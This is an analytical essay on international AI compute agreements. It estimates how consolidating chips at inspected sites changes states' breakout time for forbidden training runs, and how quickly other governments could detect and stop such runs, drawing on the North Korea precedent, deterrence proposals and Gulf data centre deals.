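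Electricity records have similar limits. Perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, and cryptocurrency mines draw power in the same flat, continuous way. Scher and Thiergart calculate that a site with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, which is probably too little to stand out. Chips' computing per watt also grows about 1.6-fold each year. If that continues, a 10-megawatt site that houses 10,000 H100-equivalents today could house about 100,000 in five years, and the building would look the same in satellite images.

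Paper records can trace more chips than satellite images can, but they identify owners more often than locations. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced almost four-fifths of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, while the sites in its catalogue of large data centres hold only 15 percent of the chips. They expect investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

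Scher and colleagues rate satellites and power monitoring as very useful for checking on other states only when a site has at least 10,000 chips. They give mandatory declarations, sales records and whistleblowers the same rating for sites with as few as 16 chips. A government that wants to cheat can falsify its declarations and some of its sales records, so detecting small sites depends heavily on whistleblowers.

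A covert project has to combine many such sites, because a single site of 10,000 chips would need four years for Run A. Half a million chips in groups of 5,000 would occupy a hundred buildings. If each building had a 2 percent chance of discovery in a year, independently of the others, the chance that somebody found at least one within a year would be 87 percent. But Run A would take only about a month on half a million chips, and the chance of a discovery in that month would be about 15 percent. Other states would therefore be much more likely to discover the project during its preparation than during the training run, and finding one building wouldn't show them where the other 99 were.

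### What foreign intelligence can and cannot see

A large power with dispersed chips may not need to hide any buildings, because a site like Colossus 2 could finish Run A alone. Foreign governments know where that site is, but not which model it is training or for whom.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states can use satellites and spies to see the broad shape of a rival's investment in chips and power, and to make undeclared sites riskier to run, but can't reliably learn what a rival computes. The researchers think a successful cyberattack might reveal a great deal about one data centre for a while, but doubt that such attacks could give continuous, detailed access to everything a country's data centres do.

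If chips are dispersed, other states would have more trouble telling what a data centre is running than finding it. A government could requisition a private data centre, with its owner's help, and start a forbidden training run that looks from outside like the company's ordinary business. With no inspectors on site, other states would also miss the warning they would get if inspectors were expelled. The first sign might be a leak, a customer's complaint about lost capacity, or the finished model, so detection could easily take longer than the run.

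Technical monitoring that would show what chips are doing is not yet ready. Baker and colleagues expect that, until engineers make substantial progress, a determined state could circumvent the layers built into chips or attached to them. Layers that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes and interviews, need relatively little preparation. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, likewise describes the available mechanisms as varying in maturity and needing further testing. In the first years of an agreement, detection would therefore depend heavily on human inspectors, who can work only where the agreement lets them in.

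### Whether rivals can tell when to act

Some critics doubt that states can observe each other's AI progress well enough to respond to it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes this argument against Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Under the proposal, states deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that comes too close to achieving it.

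On this view, the main problem is that chips and data centres are poor measures of how close a country is to superintelligence. A new algorithm can matter as much, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Progress may also come in bursts that end before anyone understands them, and the work is spread across many laboratories and sites. Spying on it is provocative, because an agency that can watch a rival's progress can also steal it. The rival also has good reason to spread false information. Governments might therefore mistake a stockpile of chips meant for a national cloud service for a bid for superintelligence, or miss the new model design that actually leads there.

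Once chips are consolidated, governments can watch for breakout by checking whether the inspectors are still in the building, whether the registered chips are still there, and whether the host will let somebody check. This is easier than estimating how capable a rival's AI is, and an official can do it without knowing anything about machine learning. Governments also have less need to spy because the inspectors have a right to be there, and Article X of the MIRI draft forbids parties from interfering with one another's satellites and other remote monitoring.

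Mistaken suspicions are also easier to correct. A host under false suspicion can readmit inspectors the same afternoon, but a country wrongly believed to be months away from superintelligence has no comparable way to prove that it isn't.

This reply is convincing for declared chips, but the AI Frontiers objection still fully applies to hidden ones. Even with declared chips, other governments that saw a breach would know when the breakout began but not how much time was left, because that depends on the model weights and staff the host already has. They would still have to estimate how far along the host was to decide whether they could safely wait six days for an explanation.

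## How soon other states could stop it

After detecting a breakout, other states still have to decide on a response and carry it out. Suppose again that a host with a million running chips needs two months for Run A. If other governments notice the seizure within two days and wait the six days that the MIRI draft gives a suspected state to explain itself and admit inspectors, they have about 52 days left. That may not be enough, even though some ways of stopping the run would take only hours. In the closest historical case, governments had about six months and still failed to act in time.

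### North Korea, 2002–2006

From 1994 North Korea kept its plutonium programme frozen under an agreement with the United States. At Yongbyon, IAEA inspectors monitored about 8,000 spent fuel rods containing enough plutonium for perhaps half a dozen bombs. The agreement began to collapse in October 2002, when American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. In November the United States and its partners decided to stop the fuel oil deliveries they had promised in return for the freeze. North Korea then turned to the monitored rods for plutonium.

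| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 December 2002 | North Korea announces that it will restart its reactor |
| 22–24 December 2002 | It breaks the IAEA's seals and disables the cameras |
| 31 December 2002 | The last inspectors leave |
| 10 January 2003 | North Korea announces its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| 12 February 2003 | The IAEA's board refers the case to the UN Security Council |
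| 9 April 2003 | The Council expresses concern but takes no action |
| End of June 2003 | North Korea finishes extracting plutonium from the rods, by its own account |
| 10 February 2005 | It declares that it has nuclear weapons |
| 9 October 2006 | It carries out its first nuclear test |
| 14 October 2006 | The Council imposes sanctions over the nuclear programme |

Other states learned of the breach at once, partly because North Korea announced most of its steps. The IAEA's board then took seven weeks to refer the case to the Security Council, which took another eight weeks to express concern. North Korea had its bomb material about six months after the inspectors left and tested a bomb more than three years after that.

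The United States had aircraft that could have destroyed Yongbyon, and had considered using them in 1994. But North Korea could shell Seoul, and said it would treat sanctions as a declaration of war. Washington was preparing to invade Iraq, and China opposed sanctions. American intelligence also thought North Korea might already have one or two bombs, which made stopping the next few seem less urgent. The only measure that took effect quickly was the end of the oil deliveries, which didn't slow the work at Yongbyon and gave North Korea its stated reason for restarting the reactor.

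A host that seized a declared data centre would be doing much the same thing, taking an inspected stock on its own soil in full view. It might need only a third of the time. But chips need a great deal of electricity, and engineers might be able to fit them with remote locks, so other states would have options they didn't have with plutonium.

### Reaching a decision

Governments were slow with Iran too. Almost six years passed between its first breach of the 2015 nuclear deal's limits and the air strikes of June 2025. Even the deal's procedure for restoring UN sanctions, which negotiators had designed to be automatic, took a month. Any participant could start it, no other country could veto it, and the sanctions would return after 30 days. Britain, France and Germany started it on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions returned on 27 September. A month's delay would use up half of a two-month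 breakout.

Decisions about AI could be harder still, because governments may not agree on what counts as an emergency. A critic of the AI Futures Project's plan notes that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect missiles in flight, and both sides know it. The critic asks readers to imagine that the only sign of a launch was a consensus among experts notorious for disagreeing. Consolidation reduces this problem because expelling inspectors is almost as clear a signal as a missile on radar. But governments would still have to judge whether the host's training run was dangerous enough to justify an attack.

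The critic also objects that Plan A contains no procedure for settling disputes short of destroying the chips. In the plan's 2031 scenario, a Chinese company makes progress on models that keep learning after their release. American regulators find this dangerous and Chinese ones don't, and the two presidents threaten each other until Xi agrees to a ban. The critic doubts that either country would put its economy at the other's mercy without knowing how they would settle smaller disputes. An author of the plan replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose and would accept a better design, but that even the loose arrangement improved on the status quo.

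Kokotajlo expects governments to coordinate much more closely than they do under an ordinary treaty. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, he compares Plan A to the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, with hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact. Such contact could save days or weeks, because the officials would already know one another and have seen the same evidence. It would help less if the governments understood each other but wanted different things, as they did over North Korea.

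Agreeing on the first steps beforehand is probably the most promising way to save time. If an agreement specified that a host loses access to its chips 24 hours after it shuts out inspectors, other states would not need to meet before acting. Governments are much more likely to accept such a rule for a step they can reverse than for an air strike.

### From the quickest means to the slowest

The table ranks five ways of stopping a run by how fast each would take effect once a government decided to use it. The times are rough judgements, since no state has yet had to stop a forbidden training run.

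| Means | Time to take effect | What it depends on | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding permission messages | Hours to weeks | Locks on the chips that the host can't bypass | Until the host defeats the locks |
| Cutting outside supplies | Minutes for electricity, months for spare parts | The host's reliance on foreign suppliers | Until the host finds a substitute |
| Cyber operations | Hours with existing access, otherwise months | Preparation long before the crisis | Days to months |
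| Physical attack | Hours to days with forces in range, otherwise weeks | Military reach and willingness to risk war | Until the host replaces its chips |
| Sanctions | Months to years | Cooperation from the host's trading partners | As long as the partners cooperate |

Plan A's permission messages need a lock on every chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a security processor that would sit alongside each AI chip and could provide this lock by enforcing an operating licence. The host could continue training until its last message expired. If a message lasts a day, a host with a million chips can complete at most a fifteenth of Run A after the messages stop. If it lasts a month, the host can complete the whole run with two weeks to spare. With 10 million chips, even one day would be enough for two-thirds of Run A by the formula. Messages therefore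 have to expire sooner as the stock of chips grows, but if they expire too soon, an honest operator loses the use of its chips whenever its connection fails for a few hours.

If officials have to approve each message, an undecided government stops the run by doing nothing, whereas with the other four methods, indecision helps the host. But this also makes the messages easy to abuse. The critic of Plan A imagines China provoking a mutual shutdown because its economy depends less on AI chips than America's. Aarne and Petrie worry about hidden flaws that would let the bloc that designed the licensing mechanism restrict the other's chips in unexpected ways. One solution they consider is to give each chip two security processors, one from each bloc, and lock the chip if the two disagree. This might raise the cost of the security features from 5 to 10 percent of the chip's cost.

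The chips now in use have no such locks. If MIRI is right that secure ones are two to five years away, the fastest method would be unavailable in the first years of an agreement. A host might also secretly disable the locks before the seizure, and other states would then find out only when the messages stopped and the chips kept running.

Cutting off supplies works quickly if a site gets its electricity or gas from abroad. Mongolia, for example, imports part of its electricity from Russia and China, its only neighbours. The United States and China can power their own data centres, so this would hardly affect them. Refusing to sell a host spare parts does little in a short breakout. If each chip and its share of the equipment fails once in five years on average, a host with no spares loses less than 1 percent of its capacity during a 15-day run and about 3 percent in two months. The embargo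 would matter much more in a run that lasted years.

Cyber operations are fast only if the attacker has prepared them well in advance. Stuxnet, software that American and Israeli agencies reportedly built, took years to develop. It wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, and Iran replaced them within months. Engineers can resume an interrupted training run faster than that, from the last saved copy of the model. An attack is also hard to repeat, because the defender repairs the weakness once it is known. Cyber operations could therefore give governments that are still debating days or weeks more, but probably couldn't stop a determined host permanently.

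A physical attack takes hours or days if forces are already within range. Most of the delay comes beforehand, while governments consider how the host might retaliate. They would have less to fear from bombing a data centre in a country without nuclear weapons or powerful allies than from bombing one in the United States.

Governments can announce sanctions within hours, but the economic damage builds up over years. North Korea has carried out five more nuclear tests since the Security Council first sanctioned it for testing. For a two-month run, sanctions matter mainly as a threat that a government considers before breaking out.

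### Deterrence through sabotage

States would prefer not to use any of these methods. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, is meant to make the threat of using them enough. The argument starts from the claim that AI projects are easier to attack than to defend, because data centres are expensive, exposed and slow to replace. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, summarises the resulting forecast that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival builds superintelligence alone, so they will stop that rival by force, with cyberattacks or even strikes on its chips and power supply. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the AI powers are already in this position, with or without a treaty.

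Critics mostly doubt that governments would carry out the threat to attack. An attack could bring massive retaliation, and there may be no single event that prompts a government to launch one. States that expect a rival to gain total superiority might also accept great risks to gain it first.

Mutually assured compute destruction, the arrangement in Plan A, applies the same idea within a treaty. Each power's data centres are close to its rival and depend on the rival's messages, which removes much of the military difficulty. Tom Davidson of Forethought broadly supports Plan A but sees three ways it could fail.

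His first doubt is whether the rival would notice in time. At the speeds he estimates for an intelligence explosion in the 2030s, even a few days' delay could be too long. If the rival noticed halfway through, the state that broke the deal could save its weights and new methods before it lost its data centres, and begin the race to rebuild with a large lead. A commenter on Forethought's post objected that some experiments take a fixed time however many chips there are, but even an explosion that took a month would be over before most governments acted.

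The second doubt is that a state planning a breach could prepare to disrupt its rival's forces and fly in troops to hold its own data centres for a few decisive days. Davidson suggests banning each power's military from the country that hosts its chips and from the surrounding area. The arrangement also gets harder with more than two powers. If Europe caught up and placed some of its data centres within reach of the United States and the rest within reach of China, the United States would need China's help to stop a European breach, and China might be Europe's partner in it.

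Davidson worries most about the third problem, that the injured state might choose not to retaliate. In nuclear deterrence, fear of a counterstrike keeps a state from attacking. Here, the same fear discourages the injured state from punishing the cheater. If the United States breaks the deal and China destroys the American data centres, the United States will destroy the Chinese ones. China can therefore choose between both countries losing their data centres and neither losing them. The first option would cause certain and immediate economic damage and wouldn't help China win the race.

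The cold storage reserves make this choice even worse for China, because they survive the destruction and keep the shares from before the deal.

| | United States | China | Others | Chinese chips per 100 American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active chips in 2040 | 35% | 20% | 45% | 57 |
| Cold storage | 80% | 8% | 12% | 10 |

If China carried out its threat, it would go from having more than half as many chips as the United States to having a tenth as many, and the United States would already have a head start. If China cares mainly about winning, it should race instead. Retaliating makes sense only if Chinese leaders are convinced that a fast intelligence explosion could end in AI that nobody controls, and Davidson doubts that this conviction would survive changes in leadership and public opinion.

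By the same numbers, the American threat is more credible than the Chinese one. If China broke the deal, mutual destruction would increase the American advantage from less than 2:1 to 10:1. The deterrent would be weakest against the United States, which has the most experience building frontier AI. Splitting the reserves 35 to 20 would remove this distortion, but it would also defeat the reserves' purpose of returning both sides to their old positions, and the United States would have little reason to agree.

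Destroying data centres wouldn't be enough either, because under Plan A factories run by robots could quickly replace them. The two powers would also have to destroy the factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. Davidson notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied Washington to lift export controls on its chips, and expects far greater pressure against destroying most of the economy.

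He therefore suggests, as a possible fix, letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres on their own when they detect a violation. This would solve the hesitation problem but make false alarms much more harmful. In the earlier example of a calm year, there was still a 13 percent chance of a false alarm even after the host had shut out inspectors and refused to switch off its chips. Automatically stopping the permission messages seems much easier to defend, because a government that stopped them by mistake could start sending them again.

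### The defenders' reply

The AI Futures Project knew about these problems when it published the plan. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by one of the plan's co-authors, defends the choice of locations. It argues that American forces couldn't hold data centres in Mongolia against China, but the American owners could destroy the chips as they left, so China would gain nothing by invading. No bombing would be needed, and both sides would go back to their reserves. If the data centres were far from the rival, the two powers might fight over them, one side might manage to keep its data centres, or both might decide that destroying the chips was too much trouble.

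The co-author suggests making the return to cold storage more attractive by adding to the reserves over time in ways that benefit both sides. The additions could include safer models that need more computing power, and large numbers of chips that can run only those models. A state would then keep some of the benefits of AI after the collapse, so it would lose less by carrying out its threat.

This answers the second doubt well. It also works well if the deal ends openly, for instance because a new president withdraws, and neither side has a head start. It is much less convincing if one side has already begun a secret intelligence explosion. The American owners would then have strong reason to keep their chips running for as long as possible. China would have to destroy the chips itself and face the same unattractive choice as before.

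The threat may well be tested. According to the same post, another co-author sees about a 50 percent chance that an international slowdown would break down or degrade significantly in its first ten years. The writer considers this a bigger danger than covert projects, and sees about a 20 percent chance that one of those would overtake the deal or force its members to respond.

### How much time an attack would gain

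Most people debating deterrence assume that an attack would work. In 2026 a researcher tested this assumption by simulating how much attacks on chips would delay superintelligence in the United States and China.

The simulation sets a target, the amount of computing needed to train superintelligence, and adjusts it for improvements in algorithms. It projects each country's chip stock from forecasts of world production and data on existing clusters. In this projection, China's share falls from about 14 percent to 9 percent by the time of the attack. The simulation also ties the speed of algorithmic progress to the chip stock, because more chips allow more experiments. It then removes the destroyed chips, reruns the projection and measures how much later the country reaches the target.

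The smallest attacks hit either the largest data centres or the chip supply chain. Destroying between 50 and 90 percent of a country's chips caused surprisingly little delay, because new chips soon replaced them. As a rough calculation, suppose the stock grows 2.25-fold a year and an attacker destroys 90 percent of it. If deliveries continue as planned, the stock returns to its pre-attack size in under ten months. After two years the country has 82 percent of the chips it would otherwise have had, which puts it about three months behind.

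Attacks on the chip factories of TSMC and SMIC caused a peak delay almost ten times as long. But these attacks work best early, before most of the chips a country will need have been built. By the time the AI is powerful enough to frighten a government into attacking, most of the chips are already in place.

A medium attack hits data centres and factories together. It stays effective for longer, because a country that has lost its chips depends more on new ones, but it doesn't raise the peak delay much. In the largest scenario, the attacker destroys 90 percent of the stock and then 90 percent of all new chips every month. This is much more effective but would require waging war on a major power for years.

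In every simulated scenario, an attack in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by three years at most. A serious attack on either power would involve several dozen targets, some with several buildings. A first strike on the United States would be almost infeasible for China, because China would have more targets to destroy than the United States would, and less ability to reach them. The simulation assumes that the defender keeps building at the planned rate, with the government replacing any private investors who pull out. If funding stopped instead, the delay would be longer.

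Governments could make up much of the loss by giving most of the surviving chips to one company. In the simulation, the leading company receives nine-tenths of both surviving and new chips and uses them all for research instead of serving customers. This nearly cancels the effect of a medium attack. After an attack on the supply chain alone, the company could end up with more chips than it would have had in peacetime.

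An invented example shows how this can happen. The leading company holds a quarter of a country's chips and uses 60 percent of them for research, so 15 percent of the national stock is used for its research. An attacker then destroys 80 percent of all the country's chips. If the company gets 90 percent of the surviving chips, stops serving customers and uses all of its chips for research, its research has 18 percent of the original stock. The attacker would have to destroy more than 83 percent of the country's chips to slow the research.

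The paper concludes that attacks on chips can delay a rival but can't hold it back indefinitely. A country that has just lost its data centres would probably trust its rival less and spend less effort on safety, so the time gained might be poorly used.

### A few known sites and no new chips

The simulation describes a race between countries that keep building, with chips spread over dozens of sites. A host that seizes a consolidated stock could be in a much weaker position. In the simulation, a country recovers from an attack by installing new chips, concentrating those that survive and improving its algorithms. The host can't easily install more chips if an agreement has stopped production or inspectors control where new chips go. If nearly all its chips are at a few declared sites, few would survive an attack that destroys those sites.

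The length of the delay then depends mainly on how many chips the host has hidden. Suppose the host has a million chips split equally among three sites and another 100,000 hidden elsewhere. If an attack destroys two of the sites, Run A takes 44 days on the third instead of 15 on all three, a delay of only about a month. If the attack destroys all three before training starts, Run A takes 146 days on the hidden chips. Run B would take 80 years on them instead of eight at the three sites, so in practice the host would have to rebuild its chip supply or find better algorithms.

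A late attack achieves less, because the host can save its partly trained model and continue training elsewhere. Each day that the million chips run saves the hidden cluster ten days. If the attack comes ten days into Run A, the hidden chips need only 46 days to finish instead of 146. If it comes after Run A ends, the host keeps the new model but loses the chips it would use to run it on a large scale.

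Better algorithms help the host too. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, then after one year the hidden chips could match today's Run A in 49 days. Destroying a consolidated stock could therefore delay a very large run for many years, but a small one for only months, unless other states also found the hidden chips in that time.

An agreement that consolidates chips but lets production continue loses much of this advantage. If the factories keep supplying the host, the attacker has to destroy them too, or new chips will replace the destroyed ones, as they do in the simulation.

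Having fewer targets makes an attack easier to carry out, but it may not make the decision to attack easier. Three data centres in the United States are simpler to hit than several dozen, but a government that bombed them would still be attacking the territory of a nuclear power. If the three data centres were in Mongolia, they would be in a country with no nuclear weapons, next to a rival that could reach them within hours.

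## Whose breakout time lengthens and whose shortens

Consolidation shortens breakout time most for a small state that hosts other countries' chips. It barely changes breakout time for a great power that keeps its chips at home, and lengthens it for states left without a facility. Other states' chances of stopping a breakout also depend on how soon they notice and how freely they can act, both of which vary by the kind of state.

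### Five kinds of state compared

The great power in the table hosts its own chips, as the United States and China would under MIRI's draft. The small host has a facility full of foreign chips, as Mongolia would under Plan A, and the owner abroad is the country that owns them. Either the small host or the owner could use the same 10 million H100-equivalents, about nine times what Colossus 2 holds. The last two states have no facility. One is a small country with 10,000 chips, and the other is a rival power that could attack another country's facility. Under dispersed compute, the owner and the rival keep their chips at home, so their rows match the great power's.

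All times are in days and refer to Run A. An asterisk marks an assumption. The training times follow from the formula at 40 percent utilization, and the margin is the sum of the first two times minus the sum of the next two.

| State | Compute | Chips it can use | Control and assemble | Train | Detect | Decide and act | Response margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great power hosting its own chips | Dispersed | 1 million* | 10* | 15 | 45* | 45* | −65 |
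| | Consolidated | 1 million* | 10* | 15 | 1* | 45* | −21 |
| Small host | Dispersed | 10,000* | 30* | 1,463 | 365* | 27* | +1,101 |
| | Consolidated | 10 million* | 14* | 1.5 | 1* | 27* | −12.5 |
| Owner with chips abroad | Dispersed | 1 million* | 10* | 15 | 45* | 45* | −65 |
| | Consolidated | 10 million* | 3* | 1.5 | 1* | 2* | +1.5 |
| Non-host with few chips | Dispersed | 10,000* | 30* | 1,463 | 365* | 27* | +1,101 |
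| | Consolidated | 10,000* | 365* | 1,463 | 365* | 27* | +1,436 |
| Rival non-host | Dispersed | 1 million* | 10* | 15 | 45* | 45* | −65 |
| | Consolidated | 100,000* | 60* | 146 | 365* | 45* | −204 |

The assumptions follow the earlier estimates where they exist. Inspectors on site report a seizure within a day. Without inspectors, a requisitioned data centre is mistaken for an ordinary business for 45 days, and a project with few chips goes unnoticed for a year. Governments take 20 days to decide on action against a small state and seven days to carry it out. Against a great power, they take 45 days to decide and act. Action against the owner abroad takes only two days, because the host can cut the electricity and the rival can withhold the chips' permission messages.

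The small host's breakout time falls from about four years to about two weeks, and its margin goes from very comfortable to negative. No other state in the table changes nearly as much. The great power needs 25 days to break out with or without consolidation. Other states learn of its breakout 44 days sooner under consolidation but are still three weeks too late.

The rival's breakout time grows eightfold, but nobody stops the rival, because its hidden chips set off no alarm. A margin of −204 days is hardly worse than one of −65, since the run finishes in both cases. Finding the project may also take longer than the estimated one year. If the rival keeps its 100,000 chips in 20 buildings, and each building has a 2 percent chance of discovery in a year, the chance of finding at least one that year is only about a third.

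For Run B, the breakout times are:

| State | Dispersed | Consolidated |
|---|---|---|
| Great power hosting its own chips | 16 months | 16 months |
| Small host | 800 years | 10 months |
| Owner with chips abroad | 16 months | 10 months |
| Non-host with few chips | 800 years | 800 years |
| Rival non-host | 3.4 years | 80 years |

These figures assume that a great power uses 10 million chips for Run B, that the rival starts with 2.8 million, as many as China has, and that each needs six months to connect its scattered sites. They also assume that the small host's facility already works as one cluster; if it didn't, the host would need more than ten months. Taking nearly all of a country's chips away from their customers would be hard to hide, so other states notice within a month even without inspectors. That leaves them about nine months or more in every case.

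### A small host with 10 million chips

With 10,000 chips of its own, the small state performs about 4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second, so Run A takes four years and Run B takes 800 years. With the seized 10 million chips, it computes a thousand times faster, so Run A takes 1.5 days and Run B takes 293 days.

It first has to take control of the chips. Suppose it spends one week replacing the operator's staff and a second installing software it has practiced with on its own small cluster. Training starts on day 14, Run A ends in the middle of day 16, and Run B would end on day 307.

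Meanwhile, the inspectors report the seizure on day 1. Other governments argue until day 21, and their forces destroy or disable the facility on day 28. That is too late to stop Run A, which ended 12 days earlier, leaving the host ample time to carry the weights away on a drive. Run B is only 5 percent complete, so the response stops it nine months before it would have finished.

The next table changes one input at a time to see which of them would save the response to Run A.

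| Change | Breakout time | Response time | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 28 | −12.5 |
| The host hasn't rehearsed and needs 28 days to control and assemble | 29.5 | 28 | +1.5 |
| The facility holds 1 million chips | 28.6 | 28 | +0.6 |
| Utilization is 20 percent | 16.9 | 28 | −11.1 |
| No run can take less than 11.6 days | 25.6 | 28 | −2.4 |
| Experiments raise the computing needed eightfold | 25.7 | 28 | −2.3 |
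| The host deceives the inspectors for two weeks | 15.5 | 41 | −25.5 |
| Governments decide in 6 days | 15.5 | 14 | +1.5 |
| Permission messages stop at once and expire within a day | 15.5 | 2 | +13.5 |

Four changes reverse the sign of the result, three of them narrowly. No single technical difficulty of training reverses it, but several together might. A host that worked at 20 percent utilization and needed eight times the computing would take 37 days, nine days longer than the response.

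A host with only a million chips would need two weeks for Run A instead of one night. If the response takes four weeks, about a million is the most chips a well-prepared small host could hold without being able to finish within that time. An agreement could keep each host below that number by spreading chips over more hosts, but there would then be more sites to inspect.

Quick decisions help just as much. The MIRI draft gives a suspected state six days to respond, so governments would have to prepare during that time and then act without further debate. Messages that expire automatically help far more than any other change, if the host hasn't found a way around the locks.

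For Run B, none of these changes comes close to reversing the sign. That would take either about 209 million chips or algorithms 21 times as efficient as today's. If efficiency triples each year, the trend that Scher and colleagues cite, algorithms will be that efficient in less than three years, and the host could then get Run B's capabilities in 14 days.

### What Gulf states and their American partners control

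The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which are paying for large data centres filled with American chips, are the closest existing examples of the small host. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) compares four of these projects as they stood in October 2025. G42 is the leading AI company in the Emirates and has close ties to the government. Humain belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund.

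| Project | Who controls the building | Who runs the computers | Special safeguards made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42 (Emirates) | G42 | Microsoft | A binding agreement between the companies, with a joint compliance committee |
| Stargate UAE (Emirates) | G42 | American firms such as OpenAI and Oracle, as planned | A framework between the two governments, with details unsettled |
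| Amazon and Humain (Saudi Arabia) | Not disclosed | Amazon | None |
| Nvidia and Humain (Saudi Arabia) | Humain | Humain | None |

In at least three of the four, a company close to the host government controls the building. They differ more in who runs the computers. Humain plans to operate everything itself at the sites with Nvidia chips, so the Saudi government would have no foreign operator to remove there, while the Emirates would have to remove one at Microsoft's sites. Microsoft has also considered separating the chips and model weights from the rest of the building, in what it calls a "vault within a vault".

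The agreement between Microsoft and G42 provides for financial penalties and arbitration in London. These might deter a company from smuggling chips, but if a government needed the chips for only two weeks, any penalty would come after it had finished using them.

Foreign firms may own most of the chips in a host state. Under a preliminary deal, the Emirates could receive up to 500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips a year, with 100,000 going to G42 and 400,000 to American firms operating there. At 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, a year's deliveries would equal 1.25 million H100s, including 250,000 for G42. Run A would take 58 days on G42's chips alone and 12 days if the American firms' chips were added. Seizing those chips would therefore make the run five times faster, if the host could link all the sites.

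Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries*, expect that nationalising and combining data centres "would not be straightforward", and recommend dividing the chips among several companies for that reason. They also point to a shortage of AI specialists in many of the countries that want chips. They do not estimate how much delay either difficulty would cause. In the worked example, the difficulties would have to delay the host about 12 days longer than assumed to make the margin positive, which seems quite possible for a government doing this for the first time.

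They consider the threat to refuse future export licences Washington's strongest tool, because AI chips last only three to five years. The threat gives a host good reason to keep its promises as long as it wants new chips. But a host would lose almost none of its existing chips during a two-week breakout, and a government that expected a decisive advantage from Run A might not mind losing its supplier.

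The lifespan of chips also limits how large a Gulf stock could become. At 1.25 million H100-equivalents a year, the Emirates would need eight years to reach 10 million, and the first deliveries would have worn out by then. The stock would level off at roughly 4 to 6 million unless newer chips were faster, as they have been so far. A stock of 10 million in one host state is therefore somewhat more than present plans for the Gulf would provide, but it is within the scale of Plan A, under which the world has 200 million chips by 2029.

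A host state could begin a seizure with a legal order instead of soldiers. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that host governments may have lawful powers to make companies disclose data or change how they operate. A host could use such an order to get passwords and files before it broke any rule of an AI agreement, and so before the breakout clock started.

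### Whether Mongolia and Canada would agree

Plan A relies on two host states that have not asked for the role. Friedman objects that it treats these sovereign states as convenient locations, and he expects them to bargain over access to technology, exemptions, security guarantees and a share of the profits. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies make the chips or the machines used to produce them, would bargain too. The plan's expectation that worldwide participation would be surprisingly easy does not account for these negotiations. Friedman adds that placing infrastructure abroad so that a rival can destroy it also invites seizure.

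Kokotajlo responds in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that if Canada doesn't want the data centres, the parties can pick a country that does. He expects many candidates, because hosting would give a country like Mongolia, which has no AI industry, some say in how AI develops. It might get insight into the work at the sites, or even own some of them. He acknowledges that a host could destroy the chips on its soil, and calls giving it that power a huge concession.

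The incentives that might persuade a state to host the data centres would also shorten its breakout time. If Mongolia received 1 million of the 10 million chips as its fee, it could finish Run A in 15 days without taking anything from the Americans. The engineers it trained to maintain its share would also be the people it needed to run the remaining chips if it seized them.

Staff might destroy the chips before the host could use them, as Plan A expects them to do in an invasion. But destroying half of the 10 million chips would only lengthen Run A from 1.5 days to three, and a four-week response would arrive in time only if staff destroyed about nine-tenths. They would also have to act within hours, on the territory of the government they were defying.

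Placing chips abroad doesn't lengthen the owner's breakout time. Its companies already hold the passwords and employ the engineers, so it could start a forbidden run remotely within days. But as a sovereign host, Mongolia could cut the power to an American run without waiting for China. If neither the host nor the messages stopped the run and a rival had to send forces, the response would again take 28 days, and the margin would fall from +1.5 days to −23.5. Moving chips abroad therefore makes an owner easier to stop only as long as the host doesn't side with it.

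### Great powers with their chips at home

The table gives a great power 25 days in both cases because consolidation under MIRI's draft would leave that country's large data centres in place and mainly add inspectors.

Friedman gives a reason to think requisition would be slower than this in the United States, where the laboratories and data centres are private, Congress controls legislation and spending, courts judge property claims, and individual states influence energy and construction. He argues that Plan A assumes the US government can command industry as China's can. If a lawsuit delayed requisition by 60 days, breakout under dispersed compute would take 85 days, and the lawsuit would alert the world as reliably as any inspector.

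Consolidation might remove this legal obstacle. An American government would need legal powers to count, move and shut down private chips before it could carry out an agreement. Scher and colleagues suggest eminent domain, the power to take private property for public use with compensation. A later president could try to use the same powers for a breakout. Consolidation would then shorten even a great power's breakout time by however long the courts would otherwise have delayed the breakout.

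The 1952 seizure of the American steel industry suggests that the delay would matter more for a long run than for a short one. President Truman ordered the government to take over most of the country's steel mills on 8 April, to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled the seizure unlawful 55 days later, on 2 June. A president who acted first and went to court afterwards could have finished Run A in less than half that time, but Run B takes 16 months, which is long enough for judges to stop it.

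The claim that consolidation hardly changes a great power's breakout time therefore seems right for Run A, if the president is willing to act before the courts do. It is less certain for Run B. Other states get extra warning in both cases, but in Run A it helps only if they can decide and act against a nuclear power within 24 days.

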